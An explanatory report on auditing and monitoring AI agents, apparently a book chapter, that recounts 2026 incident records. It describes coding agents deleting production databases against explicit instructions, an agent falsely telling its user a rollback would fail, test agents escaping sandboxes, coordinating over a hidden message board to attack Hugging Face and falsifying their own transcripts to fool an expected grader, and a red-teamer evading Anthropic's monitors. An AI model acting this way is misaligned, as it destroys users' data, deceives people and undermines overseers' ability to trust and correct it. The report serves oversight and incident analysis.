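Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported at the end of August that monitoring had been extended to most other internal use of agents. It also acknowledged that there had been a gap in monitoring evaluations, since Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A new monitor for high-risk evaluations can block an attempt to leave the test environment before the tool call runs, then end the task and alert a person.

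Human review had been a bottleneck elsewhere at Anthropic. In spring 2026, the company was producing new training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and problems arose faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. This is much like the congestion in Jin and colleagues' model.

### METR's 44 incidents

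METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had unusual access to four developers for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR also compiled cases in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intentions. There are 44 so far in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*:

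| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

The list cannot be used to rank the companies. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases at least partly because METR included only incidents that a company had described in enough detail. The list also cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur, because METR chose the cases it found most interesting from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating.

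In 25 of the incidents the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it. These findings partly reflect how METR found the cases, since an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to end up on the list. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

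According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to evade monitors in the same way.

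METR judged that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation, though someone would first need a reason to investigate.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on companies to log such cases systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review the investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the same models. If every company kept its log by the same rules, the next count of such cases would also be easier to interpret.

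### Violations nobody flagged

A lack of alerts can mean that a monitor found nothing to report or that it wasn't running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by the monitors. The employee's agent started sub-agents, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

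In another case, blocking software for biological risks was switched off for nearly a year on traffic from outside contractors who rated model outputs. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the log of what the software would have flagged, so anyone counting flags would have found none across the period's roughly 133 million exchanges. An auditor can test for such a failure by planting a few harmless violations and checking that the alerts arrive.

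Organisations that keep transcripts can search them again for incidents they missed. When Anthropic first looked for evaluations in which its models had gained access to real systems, it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents. This is reassuring, but the software would probably have missed a violation that left no web or network address in the transcript.

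Even a rate with a clear denominator can mislead if each unit counted is only a small part of a task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its Claude Mythos Preview model found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single responses. An agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. At exactly 0.01%, if each response carried the same independent risk, a task with 500 responses would have about a 5% chance of containing such an attempt. At the same rate, the purchasing agent, with one response for each of its 20,000 daily calls, would make about two attempts a day. The monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. At exactly 0.0002%, the purchasing agent would produce about one case every 25 days. These figures include only what the monitor found, so the true rates could be higher.

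### What public documents describe

An ordinary deployer has far less data than this. Its managers can report in a survey whether they keep an inventory of agents or could prove what an agent did, but these answers are self-reports too. They need extra caution when the survey's sponsor sells logging or identity-management software, or when the question is about confidence. The purchasing firm would learn more by picking 20 payments from the bank's record and trying to answer the five audit questions for each. If it could not establish who had authorised three of them, it could estimate that its records fail in about one case in seven, though a sample this small makes the estimate very rough.

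Outsiders have to rely on what organisations and researchers publish. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about systems that act through tools. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other material, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each document described the means of controlling and correcting an agent:

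| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| Handing a problem to someone else | 7 | 43 | 13 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independence of whoever checks the work | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Undoing or repairing harm | 2 | 38 | 23 |
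| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The criteria were fairly strict. A general promise of human involvement counted only as partial unless the document made clear when the person would step in and for which actions. A model's check of its own work did not automatically count as independent, and retrying a failed task did not count as repair. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it covered the design of contestable AI in general, not agents.

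The large middle column matters as much as the small numbers on the left. Most documents mentioned review, validation or recovery but left out the details needed to judge them. For example, a document might say that payments need approval without saying whether the approver sees the recipient and amount or only the agent's summary.

Research papers account for much of the gap, often because the missing topics don't apply to them. A paper that introduces a test for agents has to explain their tools, but it has no reason to discuss refunds because no customers are involved. The 17 other documents are more relevant to deployers and showed a similar pattern. Eleven clearly described access to tools and nine described monitoring, but only one described an independent check and none described how to repair harm. There are too few documents for the exact proportions to mean much.

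Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough detail to analyse, so the sample does not represent public documentation in general, which may well be vaguer. One person did the main coding, and no second person finished checking it. The study also cannot show how many organisations lack these controls, since a company may have good controls that it does not describe publicly.

Shi and DiFranzo argue more broadly that being able to observe an agent can become a substitute for being able to hold anyone accountable. When people stop watching each step, checking depends on permissions, logs and reviewers instead. If only the logs are good, the user has to do the checking afterwards, often too late to change the outcome. They therefore recommend following one consequential action through seven stages: permission, the action itself, the record, the point where someone could have stopped it, validation,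 repair and challenge.

The paper applies this to coding agents, whose records are often excellent. A developer can see every changed line and restore the previous version. But restoring the files cannot undo a public release that people have already copied, and the records may not show whether the original request covered the changed files. The paper does not conclude that organisations should log everything, because more logging also means more surveillance of employees and customers, and does not by itself give anyone the power to put things right.

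The person harmed may also have no access to the log. If the purchasing agent wrongly cancels an order, the firm may have a record of every tool call, while the supplier has only an email from the firm's address. To challenge the cancellation, the supplier needs a reference number for the action and the name of someone who can reverse it, and needs both while the firm still has the records.

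## Case reports: businesses damaged by agents they deployed

Outsiders seldom see a firm's records of what its agents did, but when an agent deletes something that customers depend on, the people involved sometimes publish their own accounts. In four of the best documented cases, which date from between July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent damaged a production system (the live system that customers use).

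### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs the code. The agent could change the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate live and development databases. It should have left the database alone, because Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, according to Tom's Hardware, told it to make no more changes without explicit permission.

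The agent erased the data anyway, including records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin found out when he returned to the project, and he made the deletion public on 18 July.

When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had violated his instructions and had "panicked". It also claimed to have destroyed "months of work", which is hard to reconcile with a nine-day project. Its most consequential mistake was telling Lemkin that a rollback would not work, which could have led him to give up on data that still existed. Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data manually, though a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. The Stack notes that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

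Much of the public evidence consists of screenshots Lemkin posted of the agent's own statements. He also accused the agent of hiding bugs behind fake data and reports, according to NDTV. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself and called it unacceptable. He offered a refund and promised to investigate what had gone wrong. Replit also began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With the databases separated, a code freeze no longer depends entirely on the agent following instructions.

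### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

Engineers at AWS let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* summarises Amazon's position that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. In this case, however, the permissions were broader than expected.

The Financial Times made the case public in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary, they said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the event was brief and extremely limited, that it affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon's statement leaves out who noticed the problem, how soon they noticed it, and anything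 the agent wrote. The company produced an internal report but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The newspaper's sources emphasise what the agent chose to do. Both explanations can be right, because a deletion requires both sufficient permissions and an agent that decides to attempt it. An auditor should therefore ask whether an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the environment, which requires the agent's transcript, the permissions in force at the time and a record of any approval an engineer gave. Amazon's statement does not mention whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access,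 which would help under either explanation.

The parties also disagree about a second incident, which Amazon employees linked to Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon first called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A later Financial Times story, reproduced in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports a narrower denial by Amazon that the incident had affected a "customer facing AWS service".

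Internal documents may not settle such disputes either. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a document that Amazon prepared for a March 2026 meeting about outages of its website and app. The document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but according to CNBC someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Whichever version was more accurate, an auditor who received only the final one would not know about the disagreement.

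### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The fullest account is *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in which Grigorev blames himself for losing the platform behind DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. He was moving a different website to AWS, using Claude Code to operate Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, which gave the agent access to the course platform.

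Terraform can produce a plan of the changes it would make, for a person to review. Grigorev let the agent both run the plan and apply the changes. He also had automatic daily backups but had never fully tested restoring from them.

Terraform keeps a list of the systems it manages, known as a state file, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer. Without it, Terraform began rebuilding everything at about 10 p.m. on 26 February. Grigorev noticed the unexpectedly long list of new systems, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the state file from the old computer, and the agent loaded it. The agent then said it would have Terraform delete what Terraform had created, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this seemed logical, so he did not intervene. But the old state file described the real course platform, and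 at about 11 p.m. Terraform deleted the platform, along with two and a half years of students' work.

Soon afterwards, Grigorev checked the platform and found it down. He asked the agent where the database was, and it correctly answered that it had been deleted. The agent had also told him which command it was going to run, but it was wrong about what the command would do. An approval prompt showing the same explanation would probably not have helped, since Grigorev had already read it and agreed.

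AWS confirmed from its records that the request was to delete the database and all its backups. It also found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had upgraded his support plan to get faster help, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and carries out every deletion himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Each night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data.

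### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April, its founder, Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a coding tool. It had access to a file, unrelated to its task, that held a credential for Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created this credential to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data.

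Written rules were supposed to keep the agent from taking destructive actions that nobody had requested, and Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop such actions. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could reverse them, but the API that the agent used had no such delay.

The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. Nine seconds later the database was gone and, as far as Crane could see, its backups were too. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

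Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as a confession. Parts of it are easy to corroborate, since the rules existed and Railway received the request. The agent's claim that it guessed is weaker evidence, because it wrote this afterwards in answer to a question that assumed it was at fault.

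The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct later bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

It could. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that the company recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Railway's account differs from Crane's on two important points:

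| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Railway offered no way to limit them, so each one had full access | Narrower ones existed, but the process did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared | It also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and the deletion made backups look unavailable |

Crane wrote before the recovery, when he could not see the other backups. Railway partly concedes his point about credentials, because the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Others put more of the blame on PocketOS. The Daily WTF, for example, criticises the company for leaving such a powerful credential where the agent could find it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and now also delays deleting backups.

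### The four conditions

The table compares the cases on the four conditions that "trust but verify" depends on.

| Case | Could the harm be undone? | Did evidence survive? | Was the damage easy to detect? | Did someone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, although the agent said otherwise | Yes, but much of what is public is self-report | Yes, the records had gone | Yes, Replit separated its databases |
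| AWS | Service returned, after 13 hours by one account | An internal report exists | Probably, as a service went down | Yes, with mandatory peer review |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, after 24 hours and with AWS's help | Yes, AWS had a record of the request | Yes, the platform went down | Yes, agents lost the right to run commands |
| PocketOS | The data, but not the disrupted Saturday | Yes, Railway had a record of the request | Yes, the database had gone | Yes, Railway delayed deletions |

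The table makes the policy look safer than it was. Grigorev and Crane both recovered their data from copies they could not see and had not known they could rely on, so when the agent acted, neither had good reason to believe a deletion could be undone. A deployer should therefore count an action as reversible only if it has recently tested a way to undo it. Grigorev's nightly restore is a good example.

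The damage was also unusually easy to detect, because whole databases or services disappeared. If the agent had altered 50 of Grigorev's 1.9 million rows, the platform would have stayed up and he might not have noticed for months. By then he could have overwritten every backup that held the correct values.

In every case, the parties announced changes only after the damage. Fast detection could not have prevented the loss at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds and the alarm up to ten minutes. A delay before the deletion takes effect is more useful because it gives someone time to check. If the purchasing firm's agent deletes supplier files, the firm's software could hide each file for 48 hours before deleting it. This works only if someone reviews the list of hidden files every day and the agent cannot shorten the delay.

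Crane concludes more broadly that rules in an agent's instructions are advisory and that the systems it acts on must enforce them. The Replit case supports him, since the agent there also disobeyed a clear instruction. Instructions may still prevent many unreported deletions, but a deployer should not rely on them alone to protect its data.

### From single cases to collections

A well-documented case shows that a failure is possible and how it happened, which is enough to refute a claim such as "the agent won't delete anything, because we told it not to". It cannot show how often such failures occur, because that requires counting all the failures and all the occasions when one could have happened.

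The largest collection in this section is Halamish and Tokarev's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026). They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They used Claude to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. They published the work for Cyera, which sells security products for AI agents and so benefits if readers find the problem alarming.

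The 188 cases alone can't establish a failure rate, because the rate depends on how many businesses were using agents. About one business in 530 had a reported incident if 100,000 were using them, or one in 53,000 if ten million were. Only 27 of the cases date from January to November 2025, and the number rose sharply from December. Halamish and Tokarev connect the rise to the spread of coding agents. Wider use would produce more incidents even if each task were as safe as before, so the rise doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous. If incidents doubled while the number of tasks grew tenfold, the rate per task would fall by 80%.

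The category totals also raise doubts. There are 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, not 188, so either some cases are counted twice or the categories draw on the larger set. The definition is also broad. It covers a customer service chatbot for the retailer Sears whose records were exposed through a publicly accessible database, which can happen without any action by an agent.

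The real-world damage category includes 65 deletions but only 23 "silent" failures, such as invented records that pass for real data. The difference probably reflects what people notice more than what agents do. The firm would know within the hour if the purchasing agent deleted the supplier database, but it might never find out if the agent paid 2% too much for boxes every week, and even if it did, it would have little reason to publish the fact. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that businesses probably under-report exposed data and weak access controls. O'Flaherty (2026) similarly reports in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that experts think agents could be taking unsanctioned actions inside businesses without the businesses knowing.

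Successes are missing too, because people rarely publish accounts of agents that worked as intended. Even among failures, the people who write detailed accounts are unusual. Lemkin and Crane were in public disputes with suppliers, Grigorev writes a newsletter about his work, and Amazon responded only after a newspaper had published the story.

Collections can also preserve early reports that turn out to be wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that Grigorev lost the data, although AWS had restored it more than a week before the entry's date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) likewise records "significant data loss". Halamish and Tokarev, whose sources included OECD records, wrote a month after the PocketOS deletion that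 some of the data was permanently lost, which contradicts Railway's account.

The full recoveries in these cases may not be typical either. In *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, Antipov (2026) reports that in July an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent was involved at all. In October 2026, a Swedish television series lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast, and its backup failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". As at Amazon, both explanations may be partly right, because if an agent was involved, a person must have given it access.

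The label "AI-related" can also cover incidents that no agent caused. In November 2026, a wave of outages hit American banks, airlines and government systems, and many people suspected AI. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Congress was told organisations had rushed out too many software updates at once to fix security flaws that AI had found. On that account, AI helped to create the urgency, but no agent took the systems down. A collection that groups these outages with the PocketOS deletion would mix two problems with different remedies.

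A deployer can get better numbers from its own records, particularly if those records include near misses. Grigorev had a near miss on the night of the deletion, when he saw Terraform creating systems that already existed and stopped it in time. If the purchasing firm logs every deletion its agent attempts, including those that a person or a program stops, it will know how many deletions were attempted and how many went wrong.

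## Case reports: AI developers and their own agents in 2026

AI developers also run agents, mostly to train and test new models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that agents it was testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies keep transcripts that few of their customers could match, yet they learned of the break-ins between nine days and seven months after they happened.

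### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, in an isolated environment called a sandbox.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this unsanctioned board, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran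 code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents had tasks that seem to have no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In Gans and Holden's analysis, an agent with such a task earns nothing by stopping and may earn something by cheating.

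### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff and software noticed parts of this behaviour several times before anyone connected it to Hugging Face:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | The finding did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
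| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the package store had an unauthorised user and signs of takeover at administrator level | Staff rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

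The responders in June had identified the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge on 5 July were unaware of the board and its significance. So they treated the problem as a compromised service. Rebuilding the store cleared the board, but the research model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the board existed. Its agents set up a new one on 8 July.

OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems, not the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, that alert would not have come.

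Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July. The programmer Simon Willison points out that, in the notice, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an automated system but could not identify the model. Comparing records with Hugging Face allowed OpenAI to identify its agents within about a day of the alert. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account.

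Several safeguards had failed or were absent. The sandbox relied on a package store with unknown flaws. OpenAI had turned off the blocking software used in its commercial products for the test, which was meant to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors for written reasoning covered most internal use of coding agents but not these tests.

OpenAI has since tested some of these safeguards on the incident. Besides the reasoning monitor result described earlier, it found that the monitor in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff used hindsight from the investigation to improve their monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the people tuning the monitor had not seen.

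The new rules for responding to alerts may matter more. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule it would have been paused by default, but only if someone had classed the alert as severe, which the on-call staff might not have done. OpenAI is also specifying who may approve a restart, a decision that turned out badly on 7 July.

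To stop the agents, staff also had to know where they were. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### Six days of investigation

Wijk and colleagues' investigation is one of the few outside examinations of a developer's agents in which the investigators had access to full transcripts. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for a total of six days on site. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that drove most of the attack.

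The later visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily leave out agents that used the board for other purposes. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any contact with the main board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators learned only during this last visit that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the evidence, was the name of an agent. They had thought it was a phase of a joint project. The agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, so if the audit had ended after the first visit, the investigators would have misunderstood how the group was organised.

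The other main source was a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of roughly 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were messages. To estimate how many transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

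This check could not measure the information that agents also passed through other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the store. The investigators found this figure plausible but did not examine it carefully. They also had to reconstruct when each action happened, because the transcripts did not include those times. They would not have needed to do this if the agent platform had recorded the time of every tool call.

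### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool-call records that an agent had falsified. The agent had either run a different command from the one shown or altered the command's output. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones, which would have been harder to spot.

The agents did this because they expected a check. They had worked out the hidden strings within hours, but they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. This fits Graber's model, in which expecting an audit gives agents a reason to attack the record.

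In their written reasoning, at least 20% of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the investigators saw little sign that the agents wanted to disguise this reasoning. The steps that prepared a false entry also remained visible. An auditor who finds such a step should therefore doubt everything after it in that transcript and look for a second record of the same actions.

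OpenAI's report is more reassuring about the tampering, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts that the investigators received, or if OpenAI did not observe the same 96 cases. The difference matters to an auditor because a monitor that reads falsified tool calls may find nothing to flag.

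The reports differ on other points too. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, although it also discusses their preoccupation with the grader. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. A developer can protect the answers if agents want those, but it also has to protect the grader and the logs if agents want to defeat the check. Wijk and colleagues write that one agent found and shared two working Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. Neither team set out to reconcile the reports, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's before publication.

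### AI agents as investigators

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Most ran to many millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If the average transcript had only 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 240 words a minute would need about 156 hours to read it and more than 100 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors and poor judgement calls that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

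GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it powered about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have. On the independence scale in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the investigation would score at most 1 out of 3, because OpenAI supplied all the logs, and arguably 0, because the same model was used in both the attack and the investigation. That grade is a little harsh, since people chose the questions and checked some of the answers by hand. Even so, a model from another company could have reread a random sample of the transcripts, and the investigators could have looked into any disagreements.

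The purchasing firm may be tempted to use the same arrangement. If it uses the model that runs its purchasing agent to investigate a suspicious month, it should at least include some transcripts with known problems and count how many the model finds.

### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models and prompts involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their efforts to conceal their actions, their collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not address how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its response had been adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether similar incidents had occurred.

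As a result, the investigation produced a lot of information about the agents but very little about the people overseeing them. The account of who noticed what in May, June and July comes from OpenAI itself. Axios points out that the investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, even though OpenAI had acknowledged signs of trouble as early as May.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the report to 30 verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting.

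They reply that they stand by their conclusions on the questions they were asked. They accepted no payment apart from the credits, and they state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, though it was not obliged to.

The statement about redactions is a good safeguard, because OpenAI could not have hidden an important fact without the investigators saying so. However, it does not help with questions that the investigation left out. Such an agreement should let the investigators examine earlier warnings and how the company responded to them, since a company that responded badly has the most to gain from excluding that subject.

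OpenAI's own report leaves much of that gap open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models or the company's employees. The investigators supplied much of the models' reasoning, but to learn from the alert on 27 June, another organisation would need to know why the on-call staff thought the test could safely continue.

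### Months of logs

OpenAI separately searched its older records, including the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and test runs. It found that agents left the first file in the package store on 20 April, 91 days before it connected them to Hugging Face. An agent posted the first message on a board on 12 May, asking others for a file that its task required.

The search also found that, during one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. A monitor that reports only the total number of violations would have missed this. The purchasing firm should therefore grade violations by severity before it plots them, or ten misfiled invoices will look the same as ten payments to the wrong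 account.

OpenAI added details to its public description of the incident over the following weeks. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that one addition was the use of four accounts on outside services, and argues that such changes are not a failure as long as the company dates and explains them. An unannounced change would be worse, because readers could not tell what the company had known at each point.

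Other additions came from outsiders. On 7 September, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board and that the company had not disclosed this for weeks. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that independent researchers had identified further sites where agents posted messages or shared data. The agents seemed to be OpenAI's, but a public post is rarely enough to prove who sent it.

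On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). If such a process had been working in May, the team that first saw the message board could have used it to report its finding.

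### Anthropic searches its own tests

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity tests. It began on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, when it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

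- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs, it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
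- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In each case, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so neither company had noticed the mistake for about three months. Running a program to load a public web page before each test would probably have revealed it.

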